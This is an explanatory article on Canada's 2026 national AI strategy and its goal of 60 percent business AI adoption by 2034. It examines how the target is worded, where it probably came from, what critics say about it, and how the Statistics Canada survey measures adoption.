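# Canada's target of 60 percent business AI adoption by 2034

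## What the 60 percent target says

Canada's federal government wants 60 percent of the country's businesses to use artificial intelligence (AI) by 2034, up from about 12 percent. The target is part of AI for All, the national AI strategy that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June 2026. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, presented the strategy again in Montréal the next day. *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Government of Canada's release for that event, lists the strategy's six pillars: protecting Canadians and their democracy, empowering Canadians through AI education and training, powering shared prosperity, building AI infrastructure and talent under Canadian control, scaling up Canadian AI companies, and forming alliances with trusted countries.

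The adoption target is part of the third pillar, shared prosperity, where most of the help is for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in Canada are usually businesses with fewer than 500 employees. The baseline is 12.2 percent, from a Statistics Canada survey in the second quarter of 2025 that asked firms about their use of AI in producing goods or delivering services over the previous 12 months. Reaching 60 percent would be a rise of nearly 48 percentage points, almost a fivefold increase.

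### From research to use

For years, federal AI policy was mostly research policy. Ottawa announced the first national strategy in March 2017 with $125 million and centred it on a programme of research chairs, as Hemmadi and Osman recount in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (2026). A chair helps a university or institute pay for a professor and a laboratory, which gives sought-after researchers a reason to stay in Canada. The programme, managed by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, has funded more than 150 researchers, many of them tied to the three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

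Solomon, who took on the new AI portfolio in 2025, told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that July that Canada was a leader in research but its people and companies were "lagging on adoption". He suspected that many business owners held back because they had seen little tangible evidence of what the technology could do. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*, he also wanted to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He wanted the government to use Canadian-made AI itself and encourage businesses to adopt the technology.

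Solomon appointed a task force in September 2025 and gave it 30 days to make recommendations on topics including research, investment, adoption, skills and safety. CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, counted 26 members at the start; the government's final figure is 28. A wider public consultation that autumn drew more than 11,000 submissions from workers, entrepreneurs, researchers, students and community leaders, and the government released the main findings in February 2026. Solomon had promised the strategy for the first quarter of 2026, according to Global News, but it came out about two months late.

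The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* focuses on the use of AI. The first strategy centred on researchers, whereas this one has a headline target that depends on what ordinary firms do. Its premise is that to benefit from AI, Canadians "must first learn to use it." The government also reasons that people will only use what they trust, which is why a plan for economic growth covers privacy law and online safety. Research keeps its funding, with the number of chairs set to rise to nearly 200 and $130 million going to the institutes to turn their discoveries into companies.

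### Four wordings

The government has worded the 60 percent target in at least four ways, which do not quite match. Two are in the strategy, one in its list of outcomes and one in the chapter on adoption. The third is in the launch-day release from the Prime Minister's Office. The fourth is in Carney's speech, transcribed in the office's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*.

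| Where | What is to rise | From | To, by 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, list of outcomes | "business adoption of AI" | "12 percent today" | 60 percent |
| Strategy, chapter on adoption | share of businesses, "particularly SMEs", that "will have adopted AI tools" | no figure in the sentence | 60 percent |
| Launch release | "AI adoption" | "just over 12%" | 60% |
| Carney's speech | "the AI-adoption rate" | "1 in 10" | "nearly two thirds" |

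The first wording comes closest to being checkable, because its starting figure comes from a known survey. If Statistics Canada asked the same question in 2034 and 60 percent of firms answered yes, the government would have met its target on any fair reading, but the government has not committed to asking the same question. The 12 percent it describes as "today" was also about a year old at the launch, since by the strategy's own account it covers mid-2024 to mid-2025. Statistics Canada had published a newer figure, 19.2 percent, only days earlier, as Geist points out in *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons* (2026). By that figure, adoption had already risen by about 7 of the 48 percentage points between 12 and 60 percent before Carney spoke.

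The second wording, which the government calls "concrete", is looser. A firm that pays for a chatbot in 2028 and cancels in 2030 will still literally "have adopted" an AI tool by 2034. The wording also doesn't require the firm to use the tool to produce or deliver anything. In the same chapter, the government reports that only one in eight businesses has "formally integrated" AI into its operations, while nearly half of SME owners have experimented with generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code on request). Canada is therefore far from the target if adoption means formal integration, but if trying a tool is enough, it was most of the way to 60 percent before the government spent anything on the strategy.

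The phrase "particularly SMEs" adds little to the target. The strategy gives a starting figure for SMEs, about 8 percent, but sets no separate goal for them. By the government's own count, micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 99 percent of businesses, so a target for the share of all businesses is already almost entirely a target for SMEs. The 8 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 12 percent national rate. If only 8 percent of SMEs use AI, the national rate would be below 9 percent even if every large firm used it. The two figures therefore cannot come from the same measure, unless the 8 percent excludes the smallest firms and those firms are more likely to use AI. As a result, readers cannot tell from the strategy where SMEs are starting from or how far they have to go.

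The launch release omits the word "business". "AI adoption" could also mean use by individuals, which is 37 percent according to the strategy, and only the starting figure of just over 12 percent shows that the target refers to firms. In his speech, Carney described a rise from one in ten to two thirds, which would be 57 percentage points rather than 48. He was probably just rounding, since he had given the 12 percent figure correctly a few minutes earlier.

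The wordings also differ in force. In the list of outcomes, the strategy "will" increase adoption. The chapter calls the increase an "ambition", and the release calls it a goal that the strategy "targets". The mildest wording is in the web summary, the Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, where the strategy is to "help Canadian businesses use AI more". This is also the most accurate wording, because businesses decide for themselves whether to adopt AI.

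### No milestones and no penalty

The strategy doesn't define adoption, set a figure for any year between the launch and 2034, or specify consequences for anyone if the country falls short. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called it "light on timelines and details" on the day it appeared. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was harsher in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. He thought the lack of timetables and performance indicators was "one of the biggest blind spots", and he could not tell whether the Prime Minister, Solomon or a group of ministers was responsible for reaching the goals. The criticism about timetables goes slightly too far, because several of the other goals have dates, but he seems right that responsibility is unclear. The strategy opens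 with a message from the minister but names no one as responsible for the 60 percent target.

Solomon argues that setting numerical targets makes the government accountable. "Canadians deserve to have real goals", he told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit in its July 2026 *Q&A*, adding that a government can publish a strategy without any, "and then you're not accountable". He has a point, since many strategies contain no figure that a government could be embarrassed to miss, and this one does. But when the interviewer asked how the government would track progress, Solomon cited job placements and partner organisations, and when pressed on which measures work best, he said "the overall impact". The closest the strategy comes to a tracking plan is a commitment to follow the effects of AI on society, work and the economy through a new Statistics Canada measurement programme. The government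 also promises to keep reviewing and updating the plan, which leaves it free to change the target.

### The companion goals, and the odd date

The 60 percent has company. In the same list of outcomes the Government of Canada undertook to:

- help bring about as many as 250,000 new jobs by 2031 as employers take up AI;
- offer young Canadians as many as 90,000 jobs and placements connected with AI, by the same year;
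- support a 3 percent increase in gross domestic product (GDP), worth nearly $200 billion, with no date attached;
- build a world-leading supercomputer by 2031;
- give all Canadians access to free AI training, also undated.

The strategy's jobs and GDP figures are also ambiguous. The list of outcomes says "up to" 250,000 jobs, but the chapter on skills says "over" 250,000. Hemmadi and Osman reported the GDP gain as a cumulative total by 2031, which would make it much smaller than an economy that is $200 billion larger every year, but the sentence in the strategy can be read either way.

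Most of the dates fall in 2031 because AI for All is a five-year plan, but the adoption target is due in 2034, three years after the plan ends. The sequence is awkward because the jobs are supposed to come "through the adoption of AI" but are due well before the adoption target. The later date also raises the question of how both 2034 and the 60 percent figure were chosen.

No official document explains either choice. The strategy, the overview, the two releases and the speech all state the target without giving a basis for it, and none links it to the task force or the 11,000 submissions. Solomon has come closest to an explanation. When BetaKit listed the government's figures for jobs, GDP and adoption, he said of the jobs, "All the modelling that we use is based on OECD numbers", and added that the adoption rates behind that modelling were ones "we think are very attainable". The OECD,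 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly rich countries that compares their economies.

The OECD has published a projection consistent with the 60 percent target. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, four OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), estimated what share of firms in each G7 economy would be using AI ten years later. They took current adoption rates, adjusted them to make countries comparable, and assumed that AI would spread as earlier general-purpose technologies had, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms were left to adopt it. They modelled three speeds, basing slow adoption on electricity, medium on computers and the internet, and fast on mobile phones. For a group consisting of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, they projected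 adoption of between 30 and about 60 percent in 2034.

The number and the year both match, and a ten-year horizon would explain the choice of 2034, which is not otherwise tied to anything in the plan. A further hint is the strategy's forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, even before the strategy has any effect. That range lies between those Filippucci and colleagues give for the G7 countries best placed to gain (0.4 to 1.3 percentage points) and worst placed (0.2 to 0.8). The evidence is circumstantial, but this is still the most likely origin of the target on the public record.

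If the target comes from this forecast, 60 percent is the top of a range, the share Canada would reach if AI spread through its firms as quickly as mobile phones did. The economists based the range on the history of older technologies and did not assume any Canadian programme of loans or training. They counted only regular, intensive use of AI in a firm's core functions and deliberately excluded ad hoc use, such as having a language model draft an occasional email. A business that used AI only in this ad hoc way could still "have adopted AI tools" under the strategy's second wording.

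## The case for the target and the objections to it

The government has explained at some length why it wants more businesses to use AI, but not why it chose 60 percent. Critics object that the plan lacks substance, that an adoption rate is the wrong target, or that protections for workers and the public should come first. Some make more than one of these objections, but few want businesses to avoid AI.

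### Why the government wants more adoption

The government's case starts with the claim that Canada helped develop AI but few of its businesses use it. The strategy cites the pioneering work that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did in the country, then reports a "major adoption gap". Solomon made the same argument to senators in April 2026, two months before the launch, calling Canada one of the laggards of the OECD (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

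The federal government then argues that a country gains from AI only by using it. It adds that the benefits "do not flow automatically from the technology itself" but come through people who understand the technology, use it and shape it. Its written case does not claim that buying software makes a firm more productive.

The government argues that AI use depends in turn on trust and literacy, so it presents safeguards as a help to adoption and says "Trust is not a brake on innovation". Solomon told the Senate that "adoption moves at the speed of trust". As evidence, the government cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI systems. The government concludes that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints", meaning that other help can't do much until they ease.

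This is the weakest step in the argument, because the study is about public attitudes and the target is about decisions made by firms. The strategy also contains a second diagnosis that is hard to reconcile with the first. In the chapter on adoption, the government reports that 78 percent of non-adopting firms don't see what AI would do for the goods or services they provide, which it calls "a translation problem" and "not resistance". Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who supports many of the strategy's measures, makes a similar objection. He cites a survey in which firms with no plans to adopt AI named irrelevance almost ten times as often as privacy and security. The government's claim may still be partly right, because an owner who knows little about AI may call it irrelevant for that reason, but this would be a case for improving literacy rather than trust.

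In July 2026, BetaKit asked Solomon why a government should promote one particular technology at all. "We don't want just a few people to benefit from this", he said, and he did not want the gains to stop at the early adopters. He compared AI with rural broadband, the public broadcaster CBC, and the pencils and erasers that schools once had to buy. He sees AI as a general-use technology that will be used across manufacturing, farming and health care, so he thinks everyone needs a chance to use it.

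Solomon's comparisons support a policy of access better than they support a target for use. A village without a cable can't get broadband however much its residents want it, whereas a plumber who ignores AI today could be using a chatbot in five minutes. Small firms mostly face other obstacles. The government lists cost, lack of expertise and uncertainty about where to start, and a large company can hire people to deal with all of those. If Solomon is worried that big firms will pull ahead, these obstacles support his concern better than his comparisons do.

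The strategy also offers an argument for public targets beyond Solomon's point about accountability. The government says "clear, measurable targets" let it line up capital, talent and partnerships behind a shared aim. It makes this argument about its "missions", publicly funded projects that each tackle one national problem, starting with health care. The same reasoning applies to the 60 percent target, because the federal development bank, the regional agencies and the jobs ministry all have some part in adoption, and a single figure gives them a common goal.

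### The right aim with a thin plan

The Conservatives, the official opposition, attacked the plan's lack of substance. Melissa Lantsman, their deputy leader, called it "very ambitious" but "very short on details" and told reporters that Canadians expected real answers on safety, security and privacy. She also told Global News that her party did not believe the promise of 90,000 jobs for young people, because the country had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January. A Conservative could make all of these criticisms and still support business use of AI and the 60 percent target.

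Much of the technology industry liked the aim. Christian Weedbrook, who runs the quantum computing company Xanadu, told The Logic that the push for adoption was badly needed. The industry association TECHNATION saw "significant alignment" with what its members had asked for during the consultation, including a government that adopts AI early and a literacy agenda to close the adoption gap. Others were more cautious, including Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, who said "We need to see action" in BNN Bloomberg's *Tech industry hopeful about AI strategy but longing for more details* (2026).

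Carbonneau also told Global News that the government had spread its priorities broadly without a clear enough roadmap for turning Canadian AI companies into globally competitive firms. The adoption target does little to address this concern, which is different from Lantsman's. If 60 percent of Canadian businesses subscribed to American chatbots, Ottawa would meet its target, but Canadian AI companies might gain very little.

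People who agreed on little else called for dates and details, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem*. On launch day, Geist (2026) wrote in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that spending money is the easy part and that the government had put off many of the hard policy choices.

The government's partial reply is that the strategy is deliberately adaptable, because technology and geopolitics are changing too fast for a fixed plan. It also soon introduced some of the missing legislation. By 18 June, the law firm Osler's *What Canada’s ambitious AI strategy means for business* (2026) described two new bills, C-34 and C-36, as part of a regulatory approach that was "targeted rather than comprehensive". The complaint that the privacy bill had no date therefore stopped applying after about two weeks. But privacy law doesn't settle when adoption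 should reach 30 percent, and an adaptable strategy still needs milestones to show when it is failing and should change.

James Wang of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this kind of criticism most fully in *Canada Can’t Subsidize Its Way to AI Adoption* (2026). Wang agrees with the goal but argues that the plan treats adoption as a matter of cost. Its main instruments are cheaper financing, regional support and subsidized computing power, but lower costs will not persuade a firm to adopt AI if it sees no use for it.

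Wang's best evidence is a comparison of two subsidy schemes. Singapore covers up to half the price of approved AI tools, and Britain offered almost the same deal on approved software. Singapore also publishes digital roadmaps for 22 industries and gives small firms free advice on which product suits them, whereas British firms got only a catalogue. AI use among Singapore's small and medium-sized firms rose from 4.2 to 14.5 percent in a year, while the British government scrapped its scheme with most of the budget unspent. The contrast suggests that a subsidy achieves little if firms don't know what to buy, though two countries don't prove it, and business use of AI was rising across the OECD at around the same time. Wang recommends that Ottawa end every readiness assessment with a list of suitable tools and vetted vendors, fund sites where owners can see AI in use, and judge its programmes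 by how many firms put AI to use.

Wang and the government agree on the problem. Both rely on Statistics Canada's finding about firms that see no relevance in AI, and the government promises an online tool to help small firms identify practical uses. They disagree about whether most of the money addresses that problem, and Wang's doubts seem justified, because the two largest commitments to ordinary firms are a financing programme and a regional fund.

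### The wrong thing to count

A more basic objection is that Canada could reach 60 percent and be no better off. Raywat Deonandan, a professor in the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Health Sciences, raises it in *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026), an editorial for the Canadian Science Policy Centre. He argues that adoption is an input, which shows that somebody bought and installed something but not whether it worked. He imagines two hospitals that buy a triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency. He writes that both count toward the 60 percent, even though one keeps the tool and the other quietly stops using it after finding that it performs poorly on its own patients.

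The second hospital continues to count as an adopter only under the strategy's looser wording. Under the survey question behind the 12 percent figure, it would stop counting about a year after giving up. A factory would work equally well as an example and would better suit a target about businesses. More importantly, the survey question still can't distinguish a firm that gains from its AI from one that is paying for AI that has disappointed it.

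Deonandan supports the point with the history of computers. Firms spent heavily on them in the 1980s and 1990s while measured productivity barely moved, a puzzle economists called the productivity paradox. The gains came late and unevenly, after what he describes as "painful organizational rework". The episode shows that firms can buy a technology without benefiting from it. It also gives some support to an adoption target, because the firms that eventually gained from computers had to buy them first.

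He then argues that once a government sets a national target, firms report deployments, vendors sell licences that merely count as adoption, and nobody, especially the minister responsible for the target, gains by admitting that a pilot failed. This seems right about agencies and vendors but less convincing about firms, since a business gets no reward for exaggerating on a Statistics Canada questionnaire.

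Finally, a national rate doesn't show who gains. Canada could reach 60 percent adoption with large gains for a few big companies in two or three cities, while small employers, rural regions and low-paid workers get only the disruption. Deonandan would rather ask whether productivity rose, whether public services became faster or cheaper, and whether the new jobs paid better than the old ones. He proposes an independent Canadian AI Outcomes Observatory to find out. Federally funded projects would have to state in advance which outcome they expected to change and how they would measure it. The observatory would publish results on a fixed schedule, break them down by region, sector and type of worker, and keep a public register of failures as well as successes. He responds to the objection that this would add bureaucracy in a country that already moves slowly by arguing that ignorance is what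 really slows it down, because it lets governments keep funding the same disconnected pilots.

Lawrence Zhang, who also writes for ITIF, reaches a similar verdict for nearly opposite reasons in *Canada’s AI Strategy Focuses on the Wrong Firms* (2026), published two days after Wang's piece. He argues that the target counts how many firms use AI, while productivity depends on how deeply they use it. A railway that forecasts demand better can also change how it schedules maintenance, positions equipment and routes traffic, and each improvement helps the others. A clinic with 12 employees has nothing comparable to connect, and it "cannot hire a third of a data scientist". Ottawa could therefore reach its target by signing up small firms and still miss the GDP gain it hopes for. Zhang thinks large firms need clear rules on data, automated decisions and liability, better tax treatment for the cost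 of rebuilding their systems, and more competition, but not subsidies.

Zhang and Deonandan agree that the 60 percent target is a poor guide, but they would replace it with quite different policies. Deonandan fears that the gains will be concentrated in big companies, while Zhang thinks most of the gains have to come from those companies. Solomon is closer to Deonandan on this, and told BetaKit that "distribution matters". If the purpose of the target is to stop small firms from falling behind, then measuring how many businesses use AI is a reasonable choice.

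The government can also point to its separate goals for jobs and GDP, which answer part of Deonandan's case but don't provide the independence he wants. The adoption rate is also easier to measure, since a statistical agency can count users every year, whereas economists may argue for a decade over how much of a rise in GDP came from AI. It is probably sensible to keep the adoption rate as an early indicator but stop treating it as the goal. Geist comes close to this view when he writes that the real question is shifting from whether businesses will use AI to whether they can turn that use into "meaningful gains".

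### Workers and safeguards first

Labour organizations responded differently to the federal AI strategy. Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, the country's largest labour federation, welcomed the government's "proactive approach" in *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government’s AI strategy* (2026). She also called for stronger AI laws, independent oversight, protection from surveillance and discrimination, and a greater role for unions. The National Union of Public and General Employees was much harsher. Its president, Bert Blundon, said that without enforceable rules and public control of key infrastructure, the strategy is "like playing short-handed in hockey", with the whole game spent defending.

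Ottawa says it wants workers "helping shape how AI is adopted in their workplaces". NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) argues that workers do this through collective bargaining, yet the strategy contains nothing to make organizing or bargaining easier and nothing to stop employers from using AI to spy on staff. In a March brief to the Senate, the Canadian Union of Public Employees had already asked for mandatory consultation and negotiation when an employer introduces AI, limits on algorithmic decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal, and programmes for workers whom AI displaces (CUPE, 2026). Most Canadian workplaces come under provincial labour law, so Ottawa could meet only part of these demands by itself, but it could have acted for the industries it regulates, such as banking and telecommunications.

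Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, said in a statement that the plan proposed a massive boost to business adoption "with no concern for the consequences this will have for workers" (NDP, 2026). Don Davies, the party's leader in the House of Commons, rejected the premise that adoption creates jobs, saying "I think it will cost jobs" (CFJC Today).

The government has offered little evidence to answer concerns about jobs. At the launch-day briefing, reporters repeatedly asked officials how many jobs adoption would eliminate, but got no answer. The department later told Global News that there was "currently little evidence of job losses in Canada due to AI adoption" and that the net effect remained highly uncertain. It added that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not occupations were exposed to AI, but did not name the data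 behind this. Even if all of this is true, it is a poor guide to what would happen at 60 percent adoption, because it describes an economy in which few firms used AI. Solomon had himself told the Senate that, with adoption at only 12 percent, AI had not yet penetrated deeply enough for large effects on jobs to show.

The government also promises a "pro-worker" approach, in which AI adds to people's expertise rather than replacing them. It cites an OECD survey of workers in manufacturing and finance across seven countries, 80 percent of whom said that AI had improved their performance. That is encouraging, but the survey covered only people still in those jobs, not those whose jobs had disappeared.

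Other critics worry more about timing than about jobs. Sara Austin, who founded the charity Children First Canada, told Global News that the government had "put the cart before the horse" by promoting adoption before safeguards were in place. Lewis also wanted rules first: "Before rushing ahead, with no brakes, we need a robust regulatory framework." Taylor Owen, a member of the government's task force, thought that writing the protections into the strategy would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were "a core part" of its ambitions (Rieger, 2026, *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?*).

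Solomon says the safeguards are coming. In the BetaKit interview he listed bills on privacy, on children's access to social media, and on deepfakes in elections and sexual images, and he defended taking time over them because "poor policy can be more pernicious than no policy". Austin had already raised the difficulty that a bill takes months to pass and a new regulator takes even longer to set up. The government's own theory that low trust holds back adoption supports her case, because it implies that protections should come before promotion, or at least alongside it. If the theory is wrong, the government loses a large part of its argument for the strategy.

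The most thorough sceptics doubt the promise of AI itself. In *Think twice*, a citizen's guide published in July by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, Mertins-Kirkwood and Pettigrew (2026) urge Canadians to question both the promise of AI and its inevitability. By October, Mertins-Kirkwood (2026) was accusing Ottawa, in *All in at the AI casino*, of betting everything on an AI future "that may never exist". Blundon's union likewise objects that the strategy assumes AI will live up to the hype. Doubts about what AI systems can do are hard to sustain. Senators were already questioning Solomon in April about Claude Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had kept from general release while selected organizations used it to find weaknesses in their software. The sceptics have a much stronger case when they doubt whether a typical Canadian firm will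 earn anything from AI, a doubt that Deonandan and Zhang share.

### Where the views part

Some of this is a difference of priorities that no statistic will settle, such as how much protection should come before promotion. Much of the rest turns on questions of fact:

- whether a firm that reports using AI is using it for anything important to its business;
- whether Canada trails comparable countries, as Solomon says, or is roughly level with them, as Geist argues;
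- how far adoption would rise by 2034 if the government did nothing;
- whether the firms that stay away are deterred by cost, distrust or lack of knowledge, or have correctly judged that AI is of little use to them;
- whether loans, grants and free training can change what those firms do;
- whether light use by many small firms adds much to national output, or whether most of the gain needs deep use by large ones;
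- whether adoption creates more jobs than it removes, and whether the people who lose work are the ones who get the new jobs.

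## What counts as a business that uses AI

The 12 percent baseline and the newer figure of 19.2 percent both come from one yes-or-no question in the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions. Statistics Canada ran this online survey every quarter from 2020 until it ended in 2026. Other surveys from the second half of 2025, before the government set the target, put adoption at 29, 58 and 93 percent. The results differ mostly because the researchers surveyed different groups of firms and set different thresholds for how much AI a firm had to use to count as an adopter.

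### From 21,105 establishments to one percentage

Each spring from 2024 to 2026, Statistics Canada asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or delivering services" over the previous 12 months. Its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) explains the method and covers the latest round, from 1 April to 6 May 2026.

The survey samples business establishments that have employees. An establishment is a single operating unit, such as a shop, a plant or an office. Statistics Canada groups establishments by region, industry and size, then draws at random from each group, because a single random draw from all establishments could pick too few large manufacturers, or too few firms in a small province, to support any estimate for them. In spring 2026 it drew 21,105 establishments and invited a representative of each to fill in the questionnaire online.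 It received 9,251 responses, a response rate of 44 percent.

The questionnaire for Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a good idea of what those people saw, although that round asked about plans for the next 12 months. Three examples follow the question: machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2024), which presented the first results, used the same three, so respondents probably saw them in the spring rounds too. Respondents can answer yes, no or don't know. Those who answer yes then get a list of 17 kinds of AI. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are named only in that list, beside "large language models".

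That order could affect the answers. A roofer who writes quotes with ChatGPT may read "machine learning, virtual agents, voice recognition", decide that none of this describes his business, and answer no before reaching the name of the product he uses. The questionnaire doesn't define AI beyond these examples, and it sets no minimum amount of use.

Statistics Canada then weights the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 10,000 small firms and 200 large ones, and that 100 small and 50 large firms respond. Each small respondent stands for 100 firms and each large one for 4. If 20 of the small respondents and 25 of the large ones use AI, that is 45 of 150, or 30 percent of respondents. But the weighted estimate for the region is 2,100 firms out of 10,200, or about 21 percent. Statistics Canada does this for many groups at once and calibrates the weights, adjusting them until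 the weighted sample matches known totals for all businesses.

The weights can contain errors. In March 2026 the agency corrected the weights for the fourth quarter of 2025. The correction changed many published figures, and the agency had to reissue Palmer, Tam and Johnston's *Analysis on small businesses in Canada, fourth quarter of 2025* (2025). None of the AI adoption figures comes from that quarter.

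Sampling error is a minor concern. In a simple random sample of 9,251, the margin of error on 19.2 percent would be about 0.8 percentage points, and unequal weights make it somewhat larger. The 56 percent of businesses that didn't respond are a bigger concern. Weighting can make up for a shortage of small construction firms, but it can't correct the estimate if the small construction firms that fill in online forms are also more likely to use AI. If non-respondents used AI at half the rate of respondents, the true figure for 2026 would be about 14 percent. There is no direct evidence that they do, and a bias of this kind would probably affect every round, so it would distort the level more than the trend.

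### Each business counts once

The figure covers only businesses with employees, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, second quarter 2026* (2026). It excludes a freelance translator with no staff, even if she relies heavily on AI. The questionnaire is also open to non-profits and government agencies, so the rate for "businesses" includes some charities and trade associations.

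Because the result is a share of businesses, a bank with tens of thousands of employees counts the same as a café with three. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, by Bank of Canada economists Chawla and Arnburg (2026), puts the share of firms with fewer than 20 employees at about 91 percent. But Canada's 1.3 million small and medium-sized employers contribute only about half of GDP, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026).

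The national rate would rise by less than one percentage point if every large firm that doesn't yet use AI started using it, and by about nine points if one in ten firms with fewer than 20 employees went from no use to some use. If Zhang's railway already uses AI for anything, extending it to every part of its operations would not change the rate.

### Use that owners may not report

The question leaves out some of the ways firms use AI. A furniture maker whose bookkeeper chases unpaid invoices with an AI tool could fairly answer no, because the tool isn't used to make furniture. The boundary is harder to draw for service firms. An accountant who drafts a letter to a client with a chatbot is delivering a service, but drafting a job advertisement with it may not count. Statistics Canada's own list makes the boundary less clear by including marketing automation, which a fifth of AI users reported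 in 2026.

The agency's questions about businesses' plans give a rough idea of how much this wording matters. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, 17.9 percent of businesses planned to adopt software using AI within a year. A few months later, 14.5 percent planned to use AI in producing goods or delivering services, according to Wealth Professional's *Canadian business confidence dips as tariff pressures squeeze margins* (2026). The evidence is weak because the two rounds had different respondents, but it suggests that mentioning production lowers the figure by only a few percentage points.

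Staff may also use AI without the owner knowing, or without the owner seeing it as something the business does. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI at work in the previous 12 months rose from 17 percent in September 2024 to 30 percent in July 2025. The share averaged 22 percent over that period, nearly twice the 12 percent of businesses that reported using AI. The agency suggests that some of this use is "worker-driven" and happens alongside or outside any employer plan. By March 2026 the share of workers had reached 35.9 percent, according to Statistics Canada's *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* (2026). *Putting AI to work* (Roach, 2026) compares that figure with the 19.2 percent of businesses that reported using AI.

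The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a share of firms. A few large employers with many AI users could produce a high rate among workers and a low one among businesses. But the gap remains even among small firms. Over the same period, 15 percent of employees in private firms with fewer than 20 staff had used generative AI at work. In 100 firms with five employees each, that would be 75 people. They would have to work in at least 15 of the firms, and if they were distributed at random, they would work in about 56. Real users cluster in certain trades, so the actual number is probably between the two, but even the minimum, 15 percent of firms, is above 12.2 percent. It seems likely that in spring 2025 a good many small firms had someone using AI and still answered no, or would have if asked.

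### How little use is enough

A business that answers yes may have used AI very little, since one automated reply to a customer 11 months ago is enough. In 2025 Statistics Canada asked businesses that used AI how much it had reduced the tasks their employees used to do. Of these businesses, 5.3 percent said to a large extent, 32.4 percent to a moderate extent, 47.2 percent to a small extent and 15.1 percent not at all. Those reporting at least a moderate reduction made up under 5 percent of all businesses. More than a fifth of the businesses using AI had made none of the changes the agency listed, such as training staff, developing new workflows or buying cloud services.

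These answers suggest that most of the businesses behind the 12 percent used AI lightly. That had not changed much a year later, when only 44.4 percent of users in Statistics Canada's 2026 round had altered their training or staffing practices because of AI. A firm can still benefit from AI without removing any tasks. A clinic, for example, might read scans more accurately with the same staff doing the same work.

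The list of 17 types doesn't reliably show how deeply a firm uses AI, because its categories overlap. ChatGPT is a chatbot and a large language model, it processes natural language, and it runs on a neural network built with deep learning. A firm with only a ChatGPT subscription could therefore truthfully tick anywhere from one to five boxes. Only 24.8 percent of users ticked large language models in 2026. That is surprisingly few if respondents understood the term, because text generation was the most common use among the firms that Chawla and Arnburg studied.

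### Three springs, and a figure that came out on 27 May

| Round | Businesses using AI in the previous 12 months | Sampled | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 6.1% | 20,996 | 10,173 | 48% |
| Spring 2025 | 12.2% | 21,357 | 9,103 | 43% |
| Spring 2026 | 19.2% | 21,105 | 9,251 | 44% |

The trend is the most reliable part of this survey. Statistics Canada drew the sample the same way each time and asked about the same subject at the same time of year, and the increases of 6 and 7 percentage points are far larger than chance would produce. Some of the growth may still come from changing ideas of what AI is. An owner whose accounting software gained an AI assistant in 2025 could change their answer from no to yes without having decided to adopt AI.

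Statistics Canada released the 19.2 percent figure on 27 May 2026, eight days before the strategy's launch. The government may not have had time to redo such a large document and the forecasts and speeches tied to it, but it could have added a footnote about the new figure.

In its latest round, in the third quarter of 2026, the agency asked businesses about their plans to use AI but did not repeat its question about past use. One in four intended to use AI within 12 months and 52.7 percent did not, according to Wealth Professional. Plans have so far understated later use. In the third quarter of 2025, 14.5 percent of businesses planned to use AI, and by the following spring 19.2 percent reported having used it.

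### The same question with grades

In December 2025 the Bank of Canada put almost the same question to a different set of firms. Its Business Leaders' Pulse covers sales, employment, inflation expectations and similar topics, and that month it included special questions on AI. Chawla and Arnburg analysed 314 responses. Leaders had to say "to what extent" their firm used AI in producing goods or delivering services:

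- 8 percent reported significant use;
- 21 percent reported moderate use;
- 29 percent reported very infrequent use, experiments or pilot projects;
- 11 percent did not use AI but planned to start within a year.

The remaining 31 percent had no plans or didn't know. Adoption is 58 percent if any use counts and 29 percent if only moderate or significant use counts. If Statistics Canada's figure rose evenly between the two springs, it was probably near 17 percent that December, so the difference in timing doesn't explain why either figure is higher.

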